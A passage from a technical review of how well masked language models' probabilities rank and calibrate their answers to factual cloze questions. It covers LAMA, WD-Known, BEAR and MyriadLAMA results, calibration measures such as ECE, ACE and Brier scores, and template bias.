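| Random | 0.897 | 0.704 | 0.842 | 0.859 |
| Dropout variance | 0.962 | 0.850 | 0.918 | 0.912 |

TemplateDiff has no SQuAD figure because those questions have no marked subject to hide.

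Surer answers are more often right, by a clear margin, when "surer" means a higher top probability. The next table gives the share of the gap that top probability closes for each model. These shares are calculated from the published areas and accuracies; Yoshikawa and Okazaki do not report them.

| Model | T-REx | ConceptNet | Google-RE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63% | 54% | 52% | 38% |
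| BERT-large | 67% | 60% | 52% | 52% |
| RoBERTa-base | 62% | 63% | 55% | 40% |

The SQuAD column is the least reliable because it is based on 305 questions, of which BERT-base got about 43 right. A few answers changing places could noticeably change the share.

The accepted answers are still unreliable when half the gap is closed. On Google-RE, BERT-base's area of 0.775 means that, averaged over all thresholds, more than three quarters of the accepted answers are wrong. Even an order that put every correct answer first would give an area of 0.663, because the model gets so few of these facts right.

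Extra computation helped very little. Averaging 30 dropout runs lowered BERT-base's area on T-REx from 0.478 to 0.473, made no difference on Google-RE, and gave slightly worse results on the other two datasets. Using the dropout average to choose the answer as well raised accuracy over all four datasets by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The sentence score and reranking, which also need many runs, did worse than top probability in every comparison, by about 0.04 or more. This is presumably because the sentence score also covers the subject's name and the template.

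Yoshikawa and Okazaki stress that the best score depends on the model and the dataset. On T-REx, it was the log margin for BERT-base, the dropout mean for BERT-large and TemplateDiff for RoBERTa-base. But using top probability everywhere would lose little, since it was never more than 0.008 behind the best score in the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Ranking answers by dropout variance did worse than a random order in all twelve combinations, so the variance does carry information, but in the opposite direction from the one expected. Answers whose probability varied more between runs were more often right, which fits the point that low probabilities have little room to vary.

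Recent work on causal models also finds that top probability and the margin perform about equally well. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the model Qwen in English, AUROC was 0.736 with top probability and 0.734 with the margin. For the model Jais in Arabic, it was 0.595 with top probability and 0.579 with the margin. *Unsure but Certain* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.666 for LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion model, on school mathematics problems. Swapping letters in the questions lowered it to 0.575. Kissling and colleagues tested the newer masked model ModernBERT on cloze facts, but their measures do not isolate how well scores rank right answers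 above wrong ones.

### What the probabilities leave out

If top probability closes about 60% of the gap, the rest might be impossible to close, or closing it might require evidence that the model's output doesn't contain. Yoshikawa's (2025) doctoral thesis, *確信度を考慮した言語モデルの関係知識評価*, points to the second possibility. Yoshikawa trained a BERT-large from scratch on English Wikipedia, which made it possible to search all of the model's training text. For each T-REx answer, Yoshikawa searched for a training sentence containing both the subject and the word the model had predicted.

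Such a sentence existed for 94.9% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones. Answers with one were right 43% of the time, and answers without one only 2.7% of the time. Because two names can share a sentence for many reasons, the search is much better at detecting guesses than at confirming facts.

Yoshikawa then combined scores from the search with scores from the model, choosing the weights on a separate set of facts. The area fell from 0.580 with top probability alone to 0.530 with the combination on T-REx, and from 0.813 to 0.757 on Google-RE. By the formula above, that is a rise from roughly 56% to 70% of the gap on T-REx, and from about half to about three quarters on Google-RE. Combinations without the training text gained almost nothing. The search hardly helped on ConceptNet either, because common words such as "water" and "bathing" appear together in sentences unrelated to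 the question.

In the thesis, TemplateDiff alone reached 0.553 on T-REx for this retrained model, 0.027 better than top probability, which doesn't fit well with the small differences found earlier. Top probability is still a safe default, but the earlier figures from three models don't rule out a clearly better measure.

### Easy relations and hard ones

All these areas pool questions from different relations, which can make a confidence score look more useful than it is. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about capitals, of which the model gets 90% right, and 1,000 about birthplaces, of which it gets 10% right. A score that is always higher for capitals, and otherwise random, can't be used to tell which answers within either group are more likely to be right. Yet its pooled area is 0.22, which is 80% of the way from the 0.50 of a random order to the 0.15 of a perfect one.

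Google-RE allows a rough check of how much of top probability's success on LAMA comes from differences between relations, because it has only three relations and BERT-base's top probability is highest for birthplaces. The model got 439 of 2,937 birthplaces right (14.9%), and its overall accuracy implies that it got only about 5% of the remaining questions right. A score that ranked every birthplace question first, and was otherwise random, would close about 14% of the gap. Top probability closes 52%, so most of its success on Google-RE probably comes from separating right answers from wrong ones within a relation.

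The effect looks larger on T-REx, where Yoshikawa and Okazaki also computed the area separately for each relation and averaged the results. For BERT-base's top probability, the average area is 0.558, well above the pooled 0.478, although the average accuracy of 31.1% is close to the pooled accuracy. Compared with a random order, top probability lowers the area by 0.226 on the pooled questions but by only 0.131 on average within a relation. About two fifths of the pooled gain therefore seems to come from separating easy relations from hard ones.

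A perfect score would also gain less within relations, so the remaining 0.131 isn't necessarily poor. The averages show only that it is at least 36% of the gap. The true share depends on how much accuracy varies between relations, and could be much higher.

The published results are also split by type of relation, though each type still mixes several relations. Working back from the perfect areas to the accuracies and applying the same formula shows that, for BERT-base, top probability closes about 83% of the gap on one-to-one relations, 64% on many-to-one relations and 53% on many-to-many relations. For RoBERTa-base, the figures are 73%, 64% and 55%. BERT-large closes 85% on one-to-one relations and about 65% on each of the other types. The ranking works best on one-to-one relations, where each subject has a single answer that no other subject shares. This would be expected if a model assigns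 less probability to a right answer when other answers are also true.

Even within that split, relations differ widely. BERT-base is right about 62% of the time on capitals and 65% on the languages people used, but its top probability closes about 87% of the gap for capitals and 26% for languages.

Weighting relations equally can also change which score does better. For BERT-base on T-REx, the log margin had a smaller, and so better, area than top probability when all questions were pooled (0.470 against 0.478), but a larger one when areas were averaged over relations (0.566 against 0.558). Yoshikawa and Okazaki found that the margin did better on easier relations (average accuracy 41%) and top probability did better on harder ones (28%). A difference of 0.008 in a pooled area may therefore reflect the mix of questions more than the quality of the score.

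### Demanding 90% precision

The area averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use. Someone adding facts to a database needs a single, strict threshold. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) asked how many facts BERT could supply if 90% of them had to be right.

For each relation, they took the model's ten most probable words per subject, sorted all these predictions by probability, and accepted them in order until precision, the share of accepted predictions that are right, fell below 90%. Recall at that point is the share of all true facts that the accepted predictions cover. Since each relation has its own list and threshold, the measure doesn't reflect how well the model separates easy relations from hard ones.

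They suspected that LAMA made the task look too easy, because its T-REx subjects all have Wikipedia pages and its answers all fit in one token. So they built WD-Known, a random sample of over 3.9 million Wikidata facts covering the same 41 relations. Many of its subjects have no Wikipedia article, and some don't even have an English name in Wikidata. Nearly half of the facts have answers longer than one token. If a subject has several correct answers, any of them counts.

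| Relation | Recall at 90% precision, LAMA | Recall at 90% precision, WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Official language | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Spoken language | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Produced by | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Is the capital of | 0.81 | 0.006 |
| Developed by | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Has capital | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Headquartered in | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Born in | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Citizen of | 0 | 0 |

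On LAMA, 15 of the 41 relations have a recall of at least 0.05. On WD-Known, only three do, and all three are about languages.

Recall fell so far partly for a reason unrelated to confidence: a single blank can't hold a longer answer. But if half of the capitals had been too long for the blank and nothing else had changed, recall would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.30, not to 0.01. The random sample must also contain many places whose capitals BERT doesn't know, or many wrong answers that it gives with high probability, or both. Such confident errors are quite likely, because BERT always fills the blank with some token, so each question it can't answer is another chance to make one. When precision must stay at 90%, a few of these errors near the top of the list are enough to exclude every answer below them.

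BERT gets many birthplaces right, but even on LAMA, a confidence threshold strict enough for 90% precision recovers fewer than 1% of them. For citizenship, no threshold reaches that precision with the original template. Veseli and colleagues trace some of these errors to ambiguous wording. For example, given "Albert Einstein is a [MASK] citizen", BERT may answer "local". A confidence score can therefore rank answers usefully on average even when its highest-scoring answers are not reliable enough to accept unchecked.

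Recall was higher for relations with fewer possible answers and for those with more of their answers in BERT's vocabulary. The native-language relation has relatively few possible answers, many of which are in the vocabulary, and a person's native language can often be guessed from their name.

### Taking a threshold to new facts

Veseli and colleagues tested whether a probability threshold chosen on known facts still holds for facts missing from Wikidata, using seven relations. For each relation, they took the version of BERT that had done best on WD-Known, usually one trained further on facts from that relation, and set the threshold at the probability that had given 90% precision on WD-Known. They then drew 10,000 subjects without a recorded answer, discarded predictions below the threshold, and had paid annotators look up 50 of the remaining predictions on the web.

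| Relation | Recall on known facts | New predictions above threshold | Judged right | Of all 50, right with direct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of | 0.23 | 28% | 90% | 52% |
| Native language | 0.79 | 86% | 82% | 48% |
| Spoken language | 0.51 | 77% | 82% | 46% |
| Headquartered in | 0.04 | 8% | 82% | 34% |
| Language of film | 0.29 | 37% | 76% | 56% |
| Developed by | 0.11 | 2% | 62% | 50% |
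| Produced by | 0.15 | 0.8% | 22% | 20% |

Every threshold was meant to give 90%, but only the one for citizenship did. With 50 answers per relation, a result of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 90%, so chance alone could explain that shortfall, but not those in the bottom three rows.

The standard for "judged right" is also loose, because it includes answers that annotators called plausible without finding direct evidence. For native language, those answers make up 34 of the 82 percentage points. An annotator who sees an English-looking name and calls "English" plausible may be making the same inference as the model, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the answer is true. However, answers that annotators could not settle count as wrong, which lowers the figures by up to six points.

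Veseli and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the model arrives at its answers. Only 8% of the people in the citizenship sample and 16% in the native-language sample had an English Wikipedia article, so BERT had probably never read the facts about most of them, but it could still do well by generalising from their names. A product's name need not reveal who made it, and only 10% of the products had an article. Developers fall in between, since 74% of the subjects had an article, and "Final Fantasy VII is developed by Square" is almost a quotation from one. For relations of this kind, a threshold set on well-documented subjects is likely to fail on obscure ones.

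The share of answers that pass the threshold can give a warning without any annotation. If it is much lower for new questions than for known facts, the new questions differ from those used to set the threshold, and the promised precision may no longer apply. In the table, a recall of 0.15 at 90% precision means that, for products with a known maker, about one prediction passed for every six facts. For products without a known maker, fewer than one in a hundred passed. The rate for developers fell similarly, from about one in eight to one in fifty. It hardly changed for native language (88% to 86%) and citizenship (26% to 28%). Seven relations are too few to establish a rule, and the film-language threshold missed its target although its rate changed little.

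Even a threshold that works roughly as intended can let through many errors. Wikidata lacked a native language for about 7.9 million people. If 82% of the predictions above the threshold are correct, accepting them all would add about 5.6 million correct entries and 1.2 million wrong ones. YAGO, a comparable database, has succeeded partly because its validated accuracy is above 95%, so Veseli and colleagues suggest having people check the predictions before adding them. They estimate that this would cost about 40 cents per fact, compared with about two dollars for entering one by hand.

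## Whether the probabilities match the accuracy

Ranking answers by top probability closes more than half of the gap between a random and a perfect order on most of LAMA. Halving every probability would not change the ranking, so this result does not show whether answers given a probability of 0.8 are right four times out of five. Because a single answer is either right or wrong, testers check this by grouping answers and comparing each group's average probability with the share that are right.

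### Measuring the gap

The usual method sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the size of the gap in each bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) · |average confidence in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls ECE the most common calibration measure in deep learning. ECE normally uses bins of equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. This works badly when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, because one bin then holds almost all the answers and the others hold too few to estimate their accuracy reliably. The adaptive calibration error, or ACE, uses the same formula but sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins with equal numbers of answers.

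Neither measure shows the direction of the error. Signed overconfidence does, because it leaves out the absolute value, so a positive result means that the model is too sure. The Brier score does without bins. Write c for the confidence in an answer and z for the outcome, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

Ten invented answers show how the measures can disagree.

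| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

With these two groups as bins, ACE is 0.3 and signed overconfidence is zero, although every confidence is 0.3 away from the accuracy of its group. Signed overconfidence, averaged over all the answers, always equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy, so the choice of bins doesn't affect it. It also can't be larger in size than ACE, so a large value means that the model is miscalibrated, but a model with a small value may be miscalibrated too.

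Gaps between probability and accuracy can also cancel within a bin. If the predictions in a bin all have a probability of about 0.5, and half are capitals that are always right while half are birthplaces that are always wrong, the bin adds almost nothing to ACE.

The Brier score in the example is 0.33. Someone who ignored the model and put 0.6 on every answer would score 0.24, which is better because lower is better. In general, always stating the average accuracy a gives

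a · (1 − a)² + (1 − a) · a² = a(1 − a)

since a share a of the answers are right and miss by 1 − a, and the rest are wrong and miss by a. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = a(1 − a) + average squared gap − variance of accuracy between bins

The last term improves a model's score when its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. In the example this term is zero, so the score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. A model scores better than a(1 − a) only if the improvement from separating answers is larger than the penalty for probabilities that don't match its accuracy.

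### Overconfidence on 6.5 million prompts

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured signed overconfidence with a benchmark called BELIEF. They suspected that a test with one template per relation measures the wording as well as the model, so they built a dataset, MyriadLAMA, with a hundred templates for each of LAMA's 41 T-REx relations. They wrote five per relation by hand, some of them as questions ("Who developed X?", followed by the blank), then had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times and human reviewers screen the results. They also added other names for the subjects from Wikidata, which turned 24,643 questions into 6,492,800 prompts, about 263 for each.

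A prediction counts as correct if it matches any recorded answer or alias, so both "UK" and "Britain" are accepted for John Lennon's birthplace. This accepts some correct answers that are marked wrong in LAMA. Confidence is the highest probability at the mask across the whole vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues averaged the signed gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bins of equal size. The result is average confidence minus accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives the average confidence in the last column.

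| Model | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11.0% | 0.215 | 0.33 |
| BERT-large | 11.0% | 0.205 | 0.32 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | 13.6% | 0.100 | 0.24 |
| ALBERT, smaller version | 3.6% | 0.165 | 0.20 |
| ALBERT, larger version | 9.7% | 0.055 | 0.15 |

ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. All five models are overconfident on average, even though cloze questions tend to lower confidence because some probability goes to other true completions, synonyms and less specific answers. Confident errors evidently outweigh this effect. The calibration curves for the three BERT models show low accuracy even on prompts where confidence was high.

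Some of those errors may be true statements, though. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the templates by hand and judged that 77% were specific enough that any true completion would also be a correct answer for the relation. With the other 23%, a confident prediction can count as an error even if it makes the statement true. For example, "1950" may truthfully complete LAMA's "X died in", but the expected answer is a place.

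The version with whole-word masking differs from ordinary BERT-large in only one detail of its training. When the software hides part of a word that the model splits into several tokens, it hides the other parts as well. Accuracy was only 2.6 points higher, but overconfidence was half as large. The larger ALBERT was even less overconfident, although its accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's. Masked training therefore doesn't always lead to an overconfidence of 0.2.

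Causal models can be overconfident too. Zhao and colleagues measured their confidence by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and taking the share that matched the model's main answer. When the prompt included four solved examples with the same template, Llama 2 7B was underconfident (−0.093) and Llama 3 8B slightly so (−0.058). The instruction-tuned versions were overconfident, by 0.206 and 0.080. Instruction-tuned Llama 2 was about as overconfident as BERT-large, even though it got 59% of the prompts right. This comparison is rough because BERT was given no examples and its confidence was measured differently. The two small negative figures could also result from larger errors in opposite directions that cancel out.

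### The BEAR questions

The most direct comparison of masked and causal models uses BEAR, the test with fixed answer lists. Wiland and colleagues designed it to avoid several faults in LAMA. For example, Antarctica is the answer to 72% of the questions in LAMA's on-continent relation, because the data contain many small islands near it. BEAR uses every answer in a relation about equally often, so always naming a popular answer doesn't raise a model's score.

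Two researchers independently reviewed the 234 relations in Kalo and Fichtel's dataset and removed two thirds of them. They dropped relations whose answers change, such as where someone lives, and those for which Wikidata's lists are often incomplete, such as what an object is made of. They also excluded subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about its manufacturer. For the standard version, they kept only entities whose Wikipedia pages had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. Each question has one correct answer, and random guessing would get 4.7% right.

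BEAR uses each answer equally often, which can make a model appear overconfident. Suppose that nine out of ten people with a certain kind of name speak English and one speaks Welsh. A model that has learned this gives English a probability of 0.9. If a test includes equal numbers of speakers of both languages, English is right only half the time, and the model appears overconfident by 0.4. Some of the overconfidence on BEAR could come from this mismatch between the test and the world. It would affect masked and causal models alike, so it matters more for the absolute figures than for the comparison between them.

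### Models with the same accuracy

The latest version of Kissling and colleagues' study covers 21 causal and eight masked models. For the single-template results, the researchers used one sentence pattern per relation and took either the top softmax value or the margin as confidence. They computed ACE with 20 bins of nearly 390 answers each, and they call a model well calibrated if its ACE is below 0.1.

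Accuracy and calibration tend to improve together, partly because a model that is usually right has less room to be overconfident. To separate the two, Kissling and colleagues paired masked models with causal models of similar accuracy. The table shows four of the pairs, followed by ModernBERT-large, a recent masked model, and Gemma 7B, the best-calibrated of the older causal models. The last column is calculated here from accuracies averaged over several templates, so they may differ slightly from the single-template accuracies.

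| Model | Type | Accuracy | ACE, top value | ACE, margin | Brier, margin | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 18.1% | 0.454 | 0.295 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| GPT-2 medium | causal | 18.4% | 0.249 | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.150 |
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.285 | 0.156 |
| OPT-350M | causal | 19.0% | 0.265 | 0.139 | 0.177 | 0.154 |
| RoBERTa-base | masked | 16.0% | 0.482 | 0.321 | 0.291 | 0.134 |
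| OPT-125M | causal | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.186 | 0.132 |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 21.1% | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.166 |
| GPT-2 large | causal | 21.5% | 0.236 | 0.104 | 0.163 | 0.169 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.262 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 7B | causal | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.134 | 0.235 |

In every pair, the masked model's calibration error is much larger than the causal model's, and more than twice as large when measured using the margin. BERT-base's calibration curve suggests that it is overconfident in every bin. If so, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ACE, or about 0.63, while only 18% of its answers are right. The multilingual XLM-RoBERTa models do worst. The smaller one answers 11% of the questions correctly and has an ACE of 0.585.

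ModernBERT's ACE for the top value is only 0.05 lower than BERT-large's. For the margin, ModernBERT-large has a Brier score of 0.262, compared with 0.182 for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the causal model it is paired with. The smaller ModernBERT (0.289) and a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters (0.224) are closer. Recent training methods have therefore not removed the difference between masked and causal models on this test.

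### Why the margin looks better

The margin has a lower ACE than the top value for every model in the table, and Kissling and colleagues recommend it as the better signal from a single template. But the margin is the top value minus the second-highest value, so it is always lower than the top value, and lowering an overconfident model's numbers tends to bring them closer to its accuracy. For BERT-base, the fall from 0.454 to 0.295 suggests that the second-highest value averages about 0.16.

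A margin does not estimate the chance that an answer is right. If only two answers are possible and they are equally likely to be true, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5. The margin between them is then zero, even though either answer would be right half the time. Using margins as a measure of confidence should therefore make a well-calibrated model look underconfident.

In Kissling and colleagues' results on Wiki-FACTOR, a test in which the model chooses between four continuations of a Wikipedia passage, using the margin sometimes made calibration worse. For Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the ACE from 0.284 to 0.544. The model was right 59% of the time, so even complete certainty would have produced an average gap of only 0.41. The error of 0.544 must therefore come largely from underconfidence. The older GPT-2 and OPT models, which were overconfident on the same test, improved slightly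 with the margin. Whether to use the margin thus depends on whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which has to be measured first.

### A comparison with a constant

Kissling and colleagues compare their Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always stating a confidence of 0.5. All eight masked models do worse than that, even when the margin is used as the confidence. BERT-base is right 18% of the time, which makes 0.25 a lenient standard for it. Someone who had checked a sample of its answers could give every answer a confidence of 0.18 and score about 0.148, whereas the model's margins score 0.276.

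With the margin, every masked model scores worse than its constant, a(1 − a), by between 0.09 and 0.27. Most of the small causal models also score worse than their constants, but by less. The gap is 0.03 for GPT-2 medium and 0.05 for OPT-125M, while GPT-2 large does slightly better than its constant. Models clearly beat their constants starting with OPT-1.3B, which answers 31% of the questions correctly and scores 0.187 against 0.214. Gemma 7B beats its constant by 0.10.

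A score that fails this test can still be useful for deciding which answers to check. BERT's probabilities tend to be higher for right answers, while the constant gives every answer the same probability. By the formula above, a model can fail only if its squared calibration gap is larger than what it gains by separating answers. For BERT-base, the squared gap is larger by about 0.13, so correcting the probabilities while keeping their order would lower the Brier score by at least that much. Without this correction, someone who takes the numbers as probabilities would be better off without them, even where their order is useful.

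### How much the scoring contributes

The matched pairs differ in scoring method as well as training. Only the masked models are scored with pseudo-log-likelihoods, which count the evidence roughly twice, and Kissling and colleagues suspect that these scores cause the gap. Their comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the model from that of the scoring method.

A rough calculation shows how much the double counting could matter. Suppose BERT-base gives its average values on a question, 0.63 for the top answer and 0.16 for the runner-up, and the other 0.21 is spread evenly over 21 more answers. If the score has exactly squared the underlying probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling recovers them, and the top answer falls to 0.24. If the 0.21 is spread evenly over only three answers, the top answer falls to 0.40. The order of the answers does not change, so the accuracy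 is still 18%, but the overconfidence shrinks from 0.45 to between 0.06 and 0.22. GPT-2 medium's average confidence, worked out from its ACE in the same way, is about 0.43. On these assumptions, the scoring method could account for the whole difference between the two models.

The test relies on the strong assumptions that all the answers are equally common in text, that the model's predictions are consistent with one another, and that the words of the template do not affect the choice. A better test would measure the probability directly at the mask.

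BELIEF uses the probability at the mask and found BERT-base overconfident by 0.215, so some overconfidence remains without the pseudo-log-likelihood. This is about half the 0.454 from BEAR, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much overconfidence the pseudo-log-likelihood adds, because the tests differ in other ways. BELIEF takes the whole vocabulary as candidates, so some probability goes to words that aren't possible answers, which lowers confidence. The answers in MyriadLAMA are also not evenly balanced.

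*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* cites Desai and Durrett (2020), who found that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated after further training on labelled examples for a different task. Such training adds a new output layer and adjusts the model to predict the right label, so the loss directly penalises confidence in a wrong answer. BERT has had no such training when it answers cloze questions. It seems safe to conclude that BERT's raw probabilities are overconfident on factual questions. It is plausible but unproven that masked training makes a model more overconfident than causal training does, because no matched comparison has used the same kind of score for both.

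### More answers to choose from

The length of the answer list also affects the calibration error. When Kissling and colleagues added options to their randomly drawn lists, both accuracy and confidence fell. In causal models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so calibration improved considerably.

Larger causal models and all the masked models improved less. With short lists, BERT-base's calibration got worse as options were added, because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence. It gave some of the added answers a higher probability than the right one, and chose them with nearly as much confidence. Beyond 15 to 20 options, the ACE of these models hardly changed.

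A fairly accurate model can look badly calibrated when it has few answer options to choose from. With five options, GPT-2 large was right 49% of the time and had a calibration error (ACE) of 0.33. On the full BEAR set, its accuracy was less than half as high, but its ACE was only 0.236. On Wiki-FACTOR, which has four options and quite different questions, OPT-6.7B had almost the same accuracy and error as GPT-2 large with five options. This suggests that the number of options explains much of the difference in calibration error between the two tests.

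### Masked diffusion models

In 2026, the largest models trained by masking are masked diffusion models such as LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). They learn to fill in blanks as BERT does, but the share of hidden tokens varies from one training example to the next. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes LLaDA's training loss as the usual cross-entropy at each masked position, with less weight per token when more of the text is hidden. The paper uses LLaDA to decide which labels apply to a text by comparing probabilities at a mask. Before any correction, the ECE was typically between 0.4 and 0.7, which is similar to or higher than BERT's error on BEAR.

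Yadav and colleagues tested LLaDA on 400 school mathematics problems. It solved 56% of them, but its average confidence across all answers was 0.988, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.428. When they swapped letters in the questions, accuracy fell to 37% but average confidence fell only to 0.982, so the ECE rose to 0.610. On a separate set of problems without typing errors, every one of LLaDA's wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95.

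Part of this mismatch comes from how the confidence is calculated. LLaDA's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, each recorded when the model fills in that token. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 0.988 chance of being right, the whole answer would be right only 30% of the time. The mean describes a typical token, so there's no reason to expect it to equal the accuracy of a complete solution. It also tends to be high because the model first fills in the blanks it is most confident about, and the tokens filled in late are easy to guess from those around them, as "San" is beside "Francisco". Yadav and colleagues draw on earlier work by Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) to argue that such a score measures whether an answer is internally consistent. A model that misreads a question and then solves the wrong problem correctly can still assign high probabilities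 throughout its answer.

In the comparison with a causal model, LLaDA and Llama 3 8B had similar calibration errors on the problems with swapped letters, at 0.610 and 0.576. However, 99.2% of LLaDA's errors had a confidence above 0.95, compared with 2.2% of Llama's. Llama's accuracy was 31.5%, so its average confidence must have been about 0.89, which is far too high but still below that cutoff. These figures give little support to the idea that masked training as such makes large models worse calibrated.

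Different definitions also make results hard to compare. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* calculates one error from all the tokens the model writes and another from only the tokens in the final answer. It notes that Li, Liu and Zhang took an ordinary average of the probabilities from one run of the model over the finished text, when every token can be checked against all the others. The review *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) lists uncertainty about whole sequences as an open evaluation problem, because the order in which a model fills in the blanks adds uncertainty that the token probabilities leave out.

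There is less evidence on factual questions, and most of it concerns properties other than calibration. Yadav and colleagues tested a correction on eleven tasks, including TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. In the data used to fit the correction, LLaDA's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.685 on TriviaQA, the highest of the eleven tasks. This suggests that its confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably for recalled facts than for most other kinds of answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) also tests LLaDA and Dream on TriviaQA, but its measure, like AUROC, concerns the ranking of answers.

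*Lost in Diffusion* (2026) tested for factual errors by having models write long answers about Wikipedia topics. It scored the answers on how many facts they gave and how many were correct. LLaDA scored 0.271 and Llama 3 8B scored 0.408, where higher is better. Giving LLaDA eight times as many steps to fill in its text made almost no difference, but Dream made fewer errors with more steps.

Poor calibration can also change the text these models generate. One common sampling method fills in every blank whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. If the model is overconfident, too many blanks pass the threshold at once, and any wrong words become part of the context for predicting the rest. Overconfidence doesn't affect a sampler that always fills in the single blank with the highest confidence, as long as the order of the confidences stays the same.

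## How a template produces confidence by itself

BERT can give an answer a high probability with hardly any information about the subject. Among BERT-base's 100 most confident answers about people's years of birth, Yoshikawa and Okazaki found that 47 were 1979 and 33 were 1944. Among its 100 most confident answers about places of death, 38 were Paris and 32 were Rome. This repetition suggests that much of the confidence came from the wording of each prompt, which was the same for every person.

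To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers hide the subject as well as the answer. They give the model "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and read the prediction at the second blank. With no person named, the model still assigns some answers higher probability than others, which is called template bias. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested the template "X is affiliated with the [MASK] religion" on BERT-base with the subject hidden. Out of a list of possible answers, "Christian" got about 90% of the probability.

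### How the template and the subject combine

Bayes' rule separates the two influences. Write x for the subject and y for an answer, and take the template as given. For two answers,

P(y₁|x) / P(y₂|x) = [P(y₁) / P(y₂)] · [P(x|y₁) / P(x|y₂)]

The first ratio on the right is the template's contribution, which the subject-free question estimates. The second is the evidence from the subject.

Suppose that when the template has no subject, a model gives "Christian" a probability of 0.90 and "Muslim" 0.05, a ratio of 18 to 1. If the subject's name favours "Muslim" by 6 to 1, the combined ratio is still 3 to 1 for "Christian", so the model gives the wrong answer despite having useful evidence. Something like this may have happened when Xu and colleagues asked BERT-base about the religion of Albanians. It answered "Christian", but changed to "Muslim" once they removed the template's contribution.

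If the model has no information about the subject, the evidence ratio is 1 and "Christian" keeps its probability of 0.90. The answer is then a guess, but its confidence is calibrated if nine in ten of the subjects are Christian. Template bias therefore works like a base rate, and it misleads on a test with a different mix of answers, such as BEAR.

The formula is only approximate for BERT because the model's predictions are not fully consistent with one another. Each mask stands for only one token, so the subject-free question presumably reflects sentences that begin with "He" more than sentences about named people.

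Even when a model's answer depends on the subject, the model may not know anything about that subject. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues note that a model could place the writer Astrid Lindgren in Sweden merely because her name sounds Swedish. They tested causal models on invented people, whom no model can have learned about. GPT-2 XL still produced thousands of answers that stayed among its top three in at least five rewordings of the question. The researchers also examined 1,209 facts that earlier studies had treated as recalled because GPT-2 XL got them right. They judged that 510 of these answers probably relied on shortcuts such as name cues, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

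### A test with evenly spread answers

If a model relies on base rates, its accuracy should fall when every answer is equally common. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a test of this, WIKI-UNI, for the same 41 relations as LAMA's T-REx facts. For each relation, they collected up to 50,000 facts with single-token answers from Wikidata and counted how often each answer occurred. They dropped answers that were rarer than the median and removed facts for the others until each answer occurred the median number of times. This left about 70,000 facts.

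The table gives averages over relations. The first two rows are for BERT-large.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by the five most common predictions | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy of BERT-large | 30.4% | 16.5% |
| Accuracy of RoBERTa-large | 23.7% | 13.6% |

The predictions hardly changed, even though the right answers changed completely. On WIKI-UNI, BERT-large's five most common answers for each relation made up 52% of its predictions, but any five words can be right for at most 7.8% of the questions. So on at least 44% of the questions, the model gave one of its five most common answers and was wrong.

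Cao and colleagues also compared BERT-large's predictions on WIKI-UNI with its probabilities when the subject was hidden. The correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They describe the model's method as "guided guessing", in which it draws from the template's distribution with moderate influence from the subject. They conclude that current masked language models cannot serve as reliable sources of facts when queried this way.

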